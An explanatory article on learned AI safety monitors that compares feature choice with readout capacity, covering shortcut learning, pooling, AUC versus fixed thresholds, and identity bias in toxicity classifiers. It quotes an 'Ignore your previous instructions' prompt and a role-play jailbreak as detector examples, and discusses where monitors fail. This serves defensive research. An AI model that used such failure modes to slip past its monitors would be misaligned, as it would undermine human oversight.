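# Feature choice and classifier capacity in learned safety monitors: which decides generalization?

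## What a monitor reads and how it decides

A learned safety monitor is a trained classifier or scorer that judges an AI system's inputs, outputs, or internal activity. Online platforms use such monitors to find abusive comments. AI companies use them to catch requests for help with crime and to grade a model's answers during training. Each monitor first turns its input into a list of numbers, called the representation or features. A trained component, called the readout, then turns those numbers into a score.

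Monitors tend to do well on test data that resembles their training data and worse, sometimes far worse, on other data. To narrow that gap, a developer can look for better features or put a larger or differently built readout on the existing ones. The question is which of the two decides how well a monitor performs on unfamiliar data.

### Four kinds of monitor

A toxicity classifier scores text for insults, threats, hatred and the like. For years researchers mostly used Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement, but it will run only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. OpenAI's equivalent accepts text or images. It returns one overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score for each category of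 harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). In an invented example, the comment "you are a worthless idiot" might return a raised flag, a harassment score of 0.9 and a violence score near zero. The classifier judges only the text, so even a model's refusal to help can trigger a flag, according to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide.

A jailbreak detector looks for prompts written to bypass a language model's safety training. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a small detector of the same name and gives two example scores, 0.001 for "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a prompt that opens with "Ignore your previous instructions".

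An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's hidden states as input. A hidden state is the vector of several thousand numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes a text. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt that asks it to play ARIA, an AI from a universe without restrictions, and to explain in that role how to synthesize "energetic materials". The probe's score was 0.896, well over its threshold of 0.5.

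A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for the response's quality. Developers train it on pairs of responses, each labeled with the one a person preferred. In the standard form (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), the probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 2.3 for A and 1.3 for B mean a 73% chance that people prefer A, as do scores of 102.3 and 101.3.

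### Representation, readout and capacity

All four fit the formula

score = g(φ(x)),

where x is the input, φ the representation and g the readout. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, divide detectors in the same way and add the threshold, which converts the score into a decision, as a separate part. The kinds of monitor differ in how much of the formula the safety training touches.

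| Monitor | φ(x) | g | Trained on the safety task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier, simple form | word counts | linear layer | g |
| Toxicity classifier or jailbreak detector, fine-tuned form | hidden state of a pretrained text model | small output layer | φ and g |
| Activation probe | hidden states of the monitored model | linear layer or small network | g |
| Reward model, usual form | hidden state at the last token | linear layer | φ and g |

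A linear readout multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In the ARIA example, Fomin first passed the hidden state through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites it as many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature, which responds to toxic role-play, had a value of 1.62 and a weight of 9.84, so it added about 15.9 to the total. The function σ then mapped the total to a score between 0 and 1.

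Capacity is the range of functions the readout can fit. A linear readout on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state, which is 4,096 numbers long, has 4,097 adjustable parameters and can produce only a flat boundary. Fomin's nonlinear alternative inserts a layer of 512 units, has about 2.1 million parameters, and can express rules that no flat boundary can, such as "flag the prompt if exactly one of these two features is present". Extra layers, units, attention heads or polynomial terms raise capacity, and penalizing large weights during training limits it.

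The capacity of a linear readout also depends on the width of the representation. A linear readout on n features can reproduce any labelling of n + 1 examples, barring degenerate arrangements. A sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features gives the readout 32 times as many weights as the raw hidden state does, so monitors trained on the two differ in both capacity and features.

### Pooling

A language model produces one hidden state per token, and a monitor usually needs one score per text. The rule that gets from many to one is pooling. Suppose the readout gives token j the score s_j. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compare several ways to combine n such scores, which in simplified form are:

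- mean: (1/n) Σ s_j
- maximum: the largest s_j
- attention: Σ a_j s_j, where the weights a_j add up to 1 and depend on the hidden states through a learned vector
- rolling window: the highest average over any run of, say, ten neighbouring tokens

How a monitor combines token scores can change its decision. If a 1,000-token prompt contains a ten-token harmful request that scores +5 per token, and every other token scores −1, the mean is −0.94 and the prompt passes. The maximum and the highest average over a rolling ten-token window are both +5, so either would flag it. If a harmless text has one stray token at +5 and the rest at −1, the maximum is +5, which causes a false alarm, while the best window averages −0.4 and the text passes.

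Pooling is neither a feature choice nor a matter of classifier capacity, since the features and the readout's weights stayed the same throughout this example. Developers can even change the pooling rule after training: one of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested is trained with the mean but takes the maximum of a moving average when used. Attention pooling is a partial exception because its learned vectors add some capacity. Taking the hidden state of a single token, as Fomin's probe and the usual reward model do, is also a pooling rule, and it relies on the language model having carried all the relevant information to that position.

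### Why fine-tuning muddles the comparison

When the language model is frozen, training adjusts only the weights of g. Fine-tuning also adjusts the language model, which for the larger Prompt Guard 2 means training all 86 million parameters. This changes the features, because training adapts φ to the labels, and it changes capacity, because training can now reach any function the whole network can compute.

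Suppose a fine-tuned detector beats a linear probe by five points on new data. The gain could come from better features or from greater capacity to fit the training data. If the detector did worse instead, fine-tuning may have erased general features that the frozen model still had, or the larger system may have fitted quirks of the training set. Separating these explanations requires comparisons that change either the features or the classifier and hold the other fixed. Using the same training data, an experimenter can keep the hidden states and replace the linear readout with a network, or keep a linear readout and replace word counts with hidden states.

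### Measuring performance

Suppose a monitor scores 100 harmless and 10 harmful prompts as follows.

| Score | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 0 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The 10 harmful and 100 harmless prompts form 1,000 pairs. The three harmful prompts at 0.8 each outscore 99 harmless ones, the six at 0.6 each outscore 95, and the one at 0.2 outscores 90. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 957 of the 1,000 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.957.

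A working monitor needs a threshold, although AUC can be computed without one. At a threshold of 0.5, this monitor flags five harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 5%, and misses one harmful prompt, a false negative rate of 10%. A 5% false positive rate may be too high, because a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. Researchers therefore also report the detection rate at 1% false positives. This monitor reaches that rate at a threshold of 0.75, where it flags one harmless prompt and catches three of the ten harmful ones, or 30%.

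The same scores give an AUC of 0.957 and a detection rate of 30%, and real probes show similar gaps. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on four chat models against twelve families of jailbreak. Average AUCs were 0.88 to 0.95, but detection rates were only 19 to 42% at a target false positive rate of 1%.

Averages can also hide a group of inputs on which the monitor does badly. At the 0.5 threshold, the monitor in the table is right on 104 of 110 prompts, or 94.5%. But suppose that ten of the harmless prompts are innocent security questions, such as how a famous data breach happened, and that four of the five false alarms fall on them. Accuracy in that group is 60%, which is the worst-group accuracy if no other group does worse. Worst-group accuracy can help expose a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but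 causes errors on later inputs. In this example, the shortcut may be security vocabulary.

### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

Suppose the same monitor scores prompts from a new source, and every score is 0.1 higher. The order of the prompts has not changed, so the AUC is still 0.957. But the threshold of 0.75 now flags five harmless prompts instead of one, and catches no more harmful ones. If every score were 0.1 lower instead, the threshold would catch none of the harmful prompts and still flag one harmless prompt.

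Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze a probe and its threshold and replaced the underlying language model with an updated version. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any case where the threshold failed. The false positive rate can also rise when prompts come from new users. Tehabsim and colleagues set a linear probe's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, and the probe flagged 12 to 20% of harmless prompts from real users.

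Failures of this sort are fairly easy to fix. Shire and Kim restored the false positive rate by resetting the threshold on harmless prompts, with no new labels. But if harmful prompts no longer score above harmless ones, no threshold will help, and the developer has to change the features, the readout or the training data. AUC on unfamiliar data is therefore the better measure for comparing the effects of features and capacity, while detection at a fixed false positive rate shows whether the monitor would be useful in practice.

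### Testing on unfamiliar data

Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the examples together, trains on most of them and tests on the rest. If the examples come from a dozen datasets, the test portion comes from the same dozen. Datasets differ in format, tone and length, and many contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can label examples from those datasets correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from.

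The leave-one-dataset-out test closes that route. Given datasets D₁ to D_K, the experimenter trains on all of them except D_i, tests on D_i, and repeats the procedure for every i. The result for each dataset is

LODO_i = Metric(f trained on everything but D_i, D_i).

Fomin used 17 datasets to apply the test to prompt attacks. Six of the datasets are purely malicious and five are purely benign. A stricter variant leaves out every dataset in a whole category of attack.

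AUC can't be computed for a dataset with only one class, so Fomin reports accuracy for each dataset and one AUC over all the held-out predictions pooled. Accuracy at a fixed threshold can be low because the classifier ranks examples poorly or because the threshold doesn't suit the dataset, and the best threshold in Fomin's data ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. A pooled AUC depends on the mix of datasets. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) includes cases in which one method beats another on each of four tasks but loses on a blend of them. The test is also easier when the collection is less varied, because a held-out dataset built by the same methods as the others resembles the training data.

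A held-out dataset usually differs from the rest in several ways at once, and other experiments try to isolate these differences. Wording changes when someone paraphrases, translates or encodes a request without changing its meaning. Luo and colleagues transform both harmful and harmless prompts so that a detector can't score well just by spotting the transformation. Topic changes when a monitor trained on text about weapons is tested on text about fraud. Length changes when a monitor trained on short prompts is tested on long ones, which could run to about a million tokens in the tests of Kramár and colleagues. Source changes when the text has a different author, purpose or labeller.

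In all the shifts above, the new data do not depend on the monitor. A deliberate attacker, however, can try prompt after prompt until one gets through, so the monitor's worst-case performance matters more than its average. A file of published jailbreaks, like the one Tehabsim and colleagues used, is still a fixed sample. Fomin warns that a detector can pass the leave-one-dataset-out test and remain open to attacks designed to evade it.

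### What would count as an answer

The case for features rests on experiments that change the representation while keeping the readout and training data fixed. If these changes greatly affect performance on unfamiliar data, while a larger readout on the same representation has little effect, then features decide generalization. The opposite pattern would favour capacity. Luo and colleagues report one result that suggests the readout matters. On identical features, logistic regression and boosted decision trees both reached an AUC of about 0.98 on familiar data, but on shifted data logistic regression averaged 0.55 and boosted trees averaged 0.75. However, the two classifiers differ in form as well as capacity, so this comparison does not show that capacity caused the difference.

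A larger readout may also improve performance on familiar data but hurt generalization to unfamiliar data. If neither changing the features nor enlarging the readout has much effect on generalization, but more varied training data does, then the training data matters more than either.

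## Why trained classifiers settle on shortcuts

Several rules usually fit the same training examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons only in the other two corners. A classifier could label all of them correctly by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or by position. A standard three-layer network learned position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed places.

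Ordinary held-out accuracy can't reveal a shortcut like this one, because the held-out pictures have the same layout as the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate. A safety monitor that classifies prompts by recognising which dataset they came from has the same flaw.

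Collecting more data does not help if the new data have the same bias. Changing the classifier's architecture can help. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have learned the position shortcut. But that design works because someone knew in advance which rule to exclude.

### Simplicity bias

When two features predict the label equally well, trained networks tend to use the simpler one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how strong this tendency is in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They defined a feature's complexity as the fewest linear pieces a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone.

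Shah and colleagues' main synthetic dataset has 50 features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. One feature is simple. Its values lie between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single threshold separates the classes. The values of each of the other 49 features fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, so a classifier needs four linear pieces to separate them. Shah and colleagues rotated the data at random so that the simple feature could not be read from any single input number.

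Scrambling the simple feature across examples after training broke its link to the label and reduced AUC to 0.5. (AUC here is the area under a precision-recall curve, but 0.5 is still chance.) When all 49 complex features were scrambled instead, AUC stayed at 1.0 and the scores barely changed. The same happened with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, including a network with 2,000 hidden units and 249 complex features to choose from. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy on the complex features, so these were not too hard to learn.

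In a harder version of the experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while the complex ones were always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone. Extra capacity neither caused nor fixed this failure, as test accuracy stayed between 94.0% and 94.9% whether the networks had one or two hidden layers and 100 or 300 units per layer.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof assumes an idealised dataset and small random starting weights. It does not cover a linear readout on frozen features, which cannot express a rule with alternating bands. In a monitor with such a readout, the choice between simple and complex features mostly happens earlier, when the backbone learns its representation. If the backbone has turned a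 complex property of the text into a direction in its hidden state, the readout can use that direction as easily as any other.

### Availability and predictivity

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons why a network might use a feature. One is predictivity, which is how often the feature gives the right label. The other is availability, which is how easily the network can extract the feature. A feature may be easy to extract, for instance, because it has a large numerical range or takes up much of an image.

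The experiment used datasets of 3,200 training examples, each generated from two variables. The core variable gave the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut variable did so no more often than that. Each input consisted of 100 numbers, produced by multiplying each variable by a chosen factor and mixing the two. The measure of bias compared a trained network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier, because some reliance is legitimate when neither variable is perfect.

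Hermann and colleagues found that networks relied on a shortcut more than on a better predictor when the shortcut was easy enough to extract from the input. In one setting, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the better predictor, and the bias toward the shortcut grew as they added layers. Networks with nonlinear units were also more biased toward the shortcut than linear ones trained on the same data.

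The paper's theory explains the contrast using the neural tangent kernel, an approximation in which a very wide network behaves like regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features, however large either is. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger a × μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is its distance from zero in an average example. The distance μ rises with predictivity, so when two features are equally predictive, the network is always more sensitive to the more available one. The proof assumes two layers, little spread within each class and a polynomial approximation to the ReLU kernel.

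In practice, availability and predictivity are harder to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label.

Hermann's result suggests that linear readouts aren't to blame for shortcuts, but the outcome changes with real hidden states. A linear classifier can often treat a single example as an exception when its inputs are real hidden states, but it can't in these experiments because the inputs, though they have 100 numbers, vary in only two directions.

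### A worked example with memory

Suppose a linear classifier learns to predict a label y, which is +1 or −1. Every example has a core feature with value b_c·y. Every example also has a shortcut feature, whose value is b_s·y in most examples but −b_s·y in the n examples where it misleads. Each misleading example has a private coordinate of size m, which is zero for all other examples. A weight on that coordinate changes only that example's score, so the classifier can memorize the example. There are too many majority examples to memorize.

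The classifier must give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Many classifiers do this. We look for the one with the smallest sum of squared weights because gradient descent on the usual logistic loss approaches it in the long run.

For a majority example, let the shortcut contribute s to the score and the core feature 1 − s. The weights are then s/b_s and (1 − s)/b_c. On a misleading example the shortcut counts against the right answer, so the two features give only 1 − 2s. The private coordinate has to supply the missing 2s, which takes a weight of 2s/m. The sum of squared weights is

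(1 − s)²/b_c² + s²/b_s² + n(2s/m)² = A(1 − s)² + Bs²,

with A = 1/b_c² and B = 1/b_s² + 4n/m². It is smallest at

s = A/(A + B).

A is the cost of using the core feature alone. B is the cost of using the shortcut alone and memorizing the exceptions.

The classifier has no trained weight on a new misleading example's private coordinate, so the example's score is 1 − 2s. The classifier gets it wrong when s is above one half, which happens when A exceeds B.

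Let b_s = 1, n = 5 and m = 2, so that B = 1 + 20/4 = 6. If the core feature is weak, with b_c = 0.2, then A = 25 and s = 25/31 ≈ 0.81. The classifier fits every training example but misclassifies new misleading examples, which score −0.61. If the core feature is strong, with b_c = 1, then A = 1 and s = 1/7 ≈ 0.14. New misleading examples then score 0.71, and the classifier labels them correctly.

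The table varies the size of the private coordinates and keeps everything else fixed.

| Memory, m | s with weak core (b_c = 0.2) | s with strong core (b_c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| very large | 0.96 | just under 0.50 |

Without memory, B is infinite, and the classifier stops relying on the shortcut even when the core feature is weak. As memory capacity grows, the classifier with the weak core feature starts to fail at just under m = 1. The added capacity hardly affects the classifier with the strong core feature, which never fails. In general, if b_c is at least as large as b_s, s cannot rise above one half, however much memory the classifier has.

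In a monitor, the representation determines the sizes b_c and b_s. Memory comes from the representation's width and anything the readout adds, such as a hidden layer. The effect of capacity therefore depends on the features. More varied training data can also compensate for the weak core feature. Increasing the number of misleading examples from five to 25 raises B to 26 and lowers s to 0.49.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result with random noise in place of the private coordinates. Without noise, a linear model learns to use only the core feature. With enough noise dimensions and a large enough shortcut, it labels new examples by the shortcut alone. The proof assumes almost no penalty on large weights and a very large training set, and it applies directly to a linear readout on frozen features. Deep networks seem to behave similarly.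 *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons accounts for much of a network's training accuracy on minority examples and has little influence on the majority.

### When larger classifiers do worse

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of image classifiers and measured worst-group error, the error rate on the group of images each classifier got wrong most often. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men. The other, Waterbirds, was to tell waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds appear against water. The researchers gave rare groups more weight in training so that every group counted equally. Without this reweighting, worst-group error was high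 at every size.

| Task | What varied | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | width of the whole network | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | number of random features in the readout | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The large models fitted every training example and had lower average error than the small ones. A developer who looked only at average error would have chosen the large models.

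The Waterbirds experiment is the closer match to a safety monitor. Sagawa and colleagues passed each image through a frozen pretrained network, applied up to 10,000 random ReLU projections to its output, and trained only a linear layer on top. The best small model used 90 projections. Since the pretrained network never changed, the rise in error came from the readout's capacity.

Sagawa and colleagues then looked for the conditions behind this effect, using 3,000 synthetic examples, 90% of which followed the shortcut. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. When the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise or made the groups equal in size, a large model did best. Small models had the advantage only if the shortcut was at least as informative as the core feature, which resembles the threshold b_c = b_s in the worked example.

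The core feature is weak in these simulations because it is noisy, and in the worked example because it is small. To fit every training example perfectly, a classifier that uses a noisy core feature must memorize a fixed fraction of them, while one that uses a clean shortcut must memorize only the minority that don't follow it. If that minority is small enough, the shortcut needs smaller weights. Sagawa and colleagues prove a theorem for linear classifiers showing that worst-group error is at least two thirds with enough noise features and can be below one quarter without any. The theorem covers a linear readout on frozen features, but it requires that at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples follow the shortcut, a far larger share than in the experiments.

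The same reasoning suggests that discarding data could help, because having fewer majority examples makes the core feature easier to use. For hair colour, Sagawa and colleagues cut the training set to 3.4% of its size so that all groups were equal in size. A large model trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the best small model trained on everything, and its average error was about the same. The damage therefore came from capacity and unbalanced data together, and balancing the data was enough to undo it. Retraining only a network's last layer on balanced data is based on a similar idea.

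### Linear readouts with too little room to memorize everything

A linear classifier can rely on a shortcut even when it has fewer weights than training examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained one on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input predicted the label perfectly. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The rest were noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on test data in which the shortcut usually indicated the wrong label. An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, did not remove the dependence on the shortcut.

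This is compatible with Hermann's finding that linear networks are unbiased, because the data differ. Puli's data include 298 noise inputs that a classifier can use to fit exceptions, while Hermann's include none. Real hidden states have thousands of directions, so Puli's setting is probably the better guide to probes.

Puli and colleagues also show that the loss function affects whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. Logistic loss keeps falling as scores move further onto the correct side, so a classifier can have higher scores on the majority than on the exceptions. They designed losses that rise again once a score passes a target, which pushes all examples towards the same score. They prove that in their linear setting, a classifier with exactly equal scores uses only the core feature, provided there are more examples than inputs. In the worked example, every exception has a private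 coordinate, so a classifier can equalize its scores by memorizing the exceptions.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) identify a cause that does not involve memorization. Their analysis applies to linear readouts and assumes two binary features, a core feature that separates the classes perfectly and a shortcut that does not. The smallest-norm classifier ignores the shortcut, but gradient descent takes extremely long to reach it. If both features have size 1 and the shortcut is right 90% of the time, the first step gives the shortcut 0.8 times as much weight as the core feature, because 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Later steps remove this weight ever more slowly, and the shortcut's relative contribution shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. A probe whose training stops early may therefore keep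 a shortcut it does not need.

A related condition appears in Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They prove that a network learns the shortcut first if

shortcut strength × (2 × majority share − 1) > core strength.

With a 90% majority, the shortcut has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. The proof covers very wide networks early in training, so it does not show which feature dominates a fully trained readout.

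A result about linear regression suggests that the way developers tune probes can introduce shortcuts. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies regression on a core feature and a correlated spurious one, each made up of many numbers. Without a penalty on large weights, and with enough examples to determine every weight, the model on average learns no dependence on the spurious feature. With a penalty it does, because splitting weight across two correlated inputs incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. A single weight of 1 has a square of 1, while two weights of 0.5 have squares that sum to 0.5. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest error on familiar data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. Tuning the penalty on familiar data therefore selects a model that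 relies partly on that feature.

Sagawa and colleagues found the opposite for their large models, whose worst-group error fell with a stronger penalty. This is probably because those models could memorize the exceptions and the penalty made memorizing harder, whereas Bombari and Mondelli's unpenalized model has too many examples to memorize. Bombari and Mondelli's theory covers linear readouts on frozen features when the features are roughly Gaussian and the readout is trained with squared error. They extend it to random nonlinear features by showing that such a model is equivalent to linear regression with a different penalty that depends on the number of features.

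### Description length and the amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression. To send someone the labels of N examples, one can first describe a rule and then correct its mistakes. The total cost, leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, is

L + N·D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. The theory assumes that a network ends up with the rule that has the lowest total.

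Consider an invented example with three rules for spotting harmful prompts. A shortcut based on a few trigger words takes 100 bits to describe and uses 0.3 bits more than necessary to encode each label. A rule based on the intent of the request takes 400 bits to describe and uses 0.1 bits more than necessary per label. A third rule also uses formatting to identify each training dataset and adjusts for how many harmful prompts that dataset contains. It takes 2,400 bits to describe and uses no excess bits per label. Below 1,500 examples, the trigger-word rule gives the shortest total description, because the intent rule saves only 0.2 bits per label and needs 1,500 labels to make up for its extra 300 bits. The intent rule gives the shortest total from there to 20,000 examples, and the formatting rule does beyond that.

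In this account, more data helps at first by ruling out the crude shortcut, but eventually hurts by making it worthwhile to learn a complicated rule that fails on any new dataset. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with a misleading colour and a watermark. They made the watermark more complex by drawing it from a larger set of patterns. The features their networks used changed with the amount of data, as the theory predicts.

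The theory doesn't assume a particular type of classifier, but the experiments trained networks, not linear readouts on frozen features. How simple a rule is to describe also depends on what the learner already has built in. If a backbone represents harmful intent as a single direction, the intent rule would be simple for a linear readout, which could then learn it from far fewer examples. On this view, better features reduce the data a monitor needs to learn the intent rule instead of the crude shortcut.

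### Activation functions and optimizers

Two networks of the same size can learn to use different features. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced ReLU with activation functions optimised for each dataset. In cases of shortcut learning, different functions led networks to use different image features. On ordinary image classification the change made little difference, which suggests that a bias towards simplicity suits those tasks. These results are relevant to monitors whose readout has a hidden layer, but not to those with a linear readout, which has no activation function to change.

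The optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training, also affects whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer and faster method. Gradient descent tends to learn features one at a time, strongest first, while Muon learns them together. Both were trained on handwritten digits with one added pixel whose location gave away the answer. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer and did better on images without the pixel. When it was bright, the pixel became the strongest feature and Muon did better. Neither optimizer was safer in general, because the result depended on the shortcut's strength relative to the core feature.

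These experiments trained whole convolutional networks, and their result does not carry over to a linear readout with one output. Muon evens out the size of a weight-update matrix across its different directions. The update for a readout with one output has only one such direction, so Muon changes the length of each step but not its direction.

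## Toxicity classifiers and mentions of identity groups

Much of the research on shortcuts in toxicity classifiers uses CivilComments, a collection of comments on news articles. A comment counts as toxic if at least half of its human raters called it toxic or very toxic, and most comments have four raters, according to *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026). The version researchers usually train on also records whether each comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim and other religion.

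Toxic comments mention these identities more often than harmless comments do, so a classifier can treat a mention as evidence of toxicity. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) gives the counts for the training set.

| | Mentions an identity | No mention |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 17,784 | 12,731 |
| Harmless comments | 90,337 | 148,186 |
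| Toxic share | 16.4% | 7.9% |

A mention of an identity group multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by about 2.3. If the rest of the comment's wording suggests a 35% chance of toxicity, a classifier that treats the mention as independent evidence raises its estimate to 55%, enough to flag the comment at a threshold of 0.5. Using mentions this way can improve average accuracy, but the extra false alarms are harmless comments about particular groups.

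On its own, a mention of an identity group is a weak predictor of toxicity. A classifier that flagged exactly the comments with such a mention would be right on 62% of the training set, while one that never flagged anything would be right on 89%. The link is stronger for some groups and in some datasets. In the human-labelled part of the dataset from *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), 75% of the examples about black people are toxic, compared with 33% of those about Native Americans.

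### Average and worst-group accuracy

The standard evaluation pairs each of the eight identities with each of the two labels, which gives 16 groups, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities. A coarser version uses only the four cells of the table above. Worst-group accuracy is usually higher in the coarser version, so results from the two are not directly comparable.

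In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained text model, on CivilComments in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy was 92.1%, but its lowest accuracy on any of the 16 groups was 55.6%.

Besides the identity shortcut, the scarcity of toxic comments could cause this gap. There are about eight harmless comments for every toxic one, so a classifier does best on average by labeling unclear cases harmless. It then misses many toxic comments, whichever groups they mention. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) argues that this scarcity is the main imbalance across the 16 groups.

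In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a classifier did worst on harmless comments that mention black people, wrongly flagging 56% of them. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 comments and reached an overall AUC of 0.940. But the classifier treated mentions of white people as a sign of toxicity. A toxic comment with no identity mention outscored a harmless comment that mentions white people only 78.0% of the time. When the toxic comment had the mention and the harmless one didn't, the toxic comment scored higher 94.8% of the time.

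### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues then tested whether the problem came from the network's features or its last layer. They froze the rest of the fine-tuned network and replaced the last layer with a new linear layer, fitted on held-out comments sampled to balance the groups. They repeated the fit ten times with different balanced samples and averaged the weights.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, while average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. Group DRO, which uses group labels to train the whole network and concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss, reached a similar 69.9% on the worst group and 88.9% on average.

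The features stayed the same, and the readout was still a single linear layer. If anything, the new readout had less capacity than the old one, because Kirichenko and colleagues used a penalty that sets many weights to zero. The gain must therefore have come from the data used to fit the readout.

Image classifiers provide more direct evidence that the features contain the core signal. On Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut, an ordinarily trained network classified 73.8% of its worst group correctly. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

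They also revisited the extreme simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues described, using images that paired a simple digit with a more complex picture. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the network's worst-group accuracy was zero. Yet in two of the three datasets, a linear classifier fitted to the network's hidden features on balanced data could still identify the complex picture. In the third, which used photographs of cars and trucks, it could do so reliably only if the digit sometimes failed to match the label in training. A network can therefore represent a feature internally even when its output ignores it, though not always well enough for a linear classifier to identify it reliably.

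### Training methods mostly change the readout

Izmailov and colleagues applied the same test to networks trained in different ways. If a training method produces better features, its advantage should remain after the last layer is refitted. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the four-group version of CivilComments. "Stopped early" means they kept the version of the network with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

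| Training method | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.0% | 78.8% |
| Classes reweighted | 63.4% | 78.5% |
| Classes reweighted, stopped early | 78.9% | 76.9% |
| Groups reweighted | 73.5% | 79.3% |
| Groups reweighted, stopped early | 74.7% | 77.0% |
| Group DRO | 70.6% | 80.2% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 80.4% | 77.3% |

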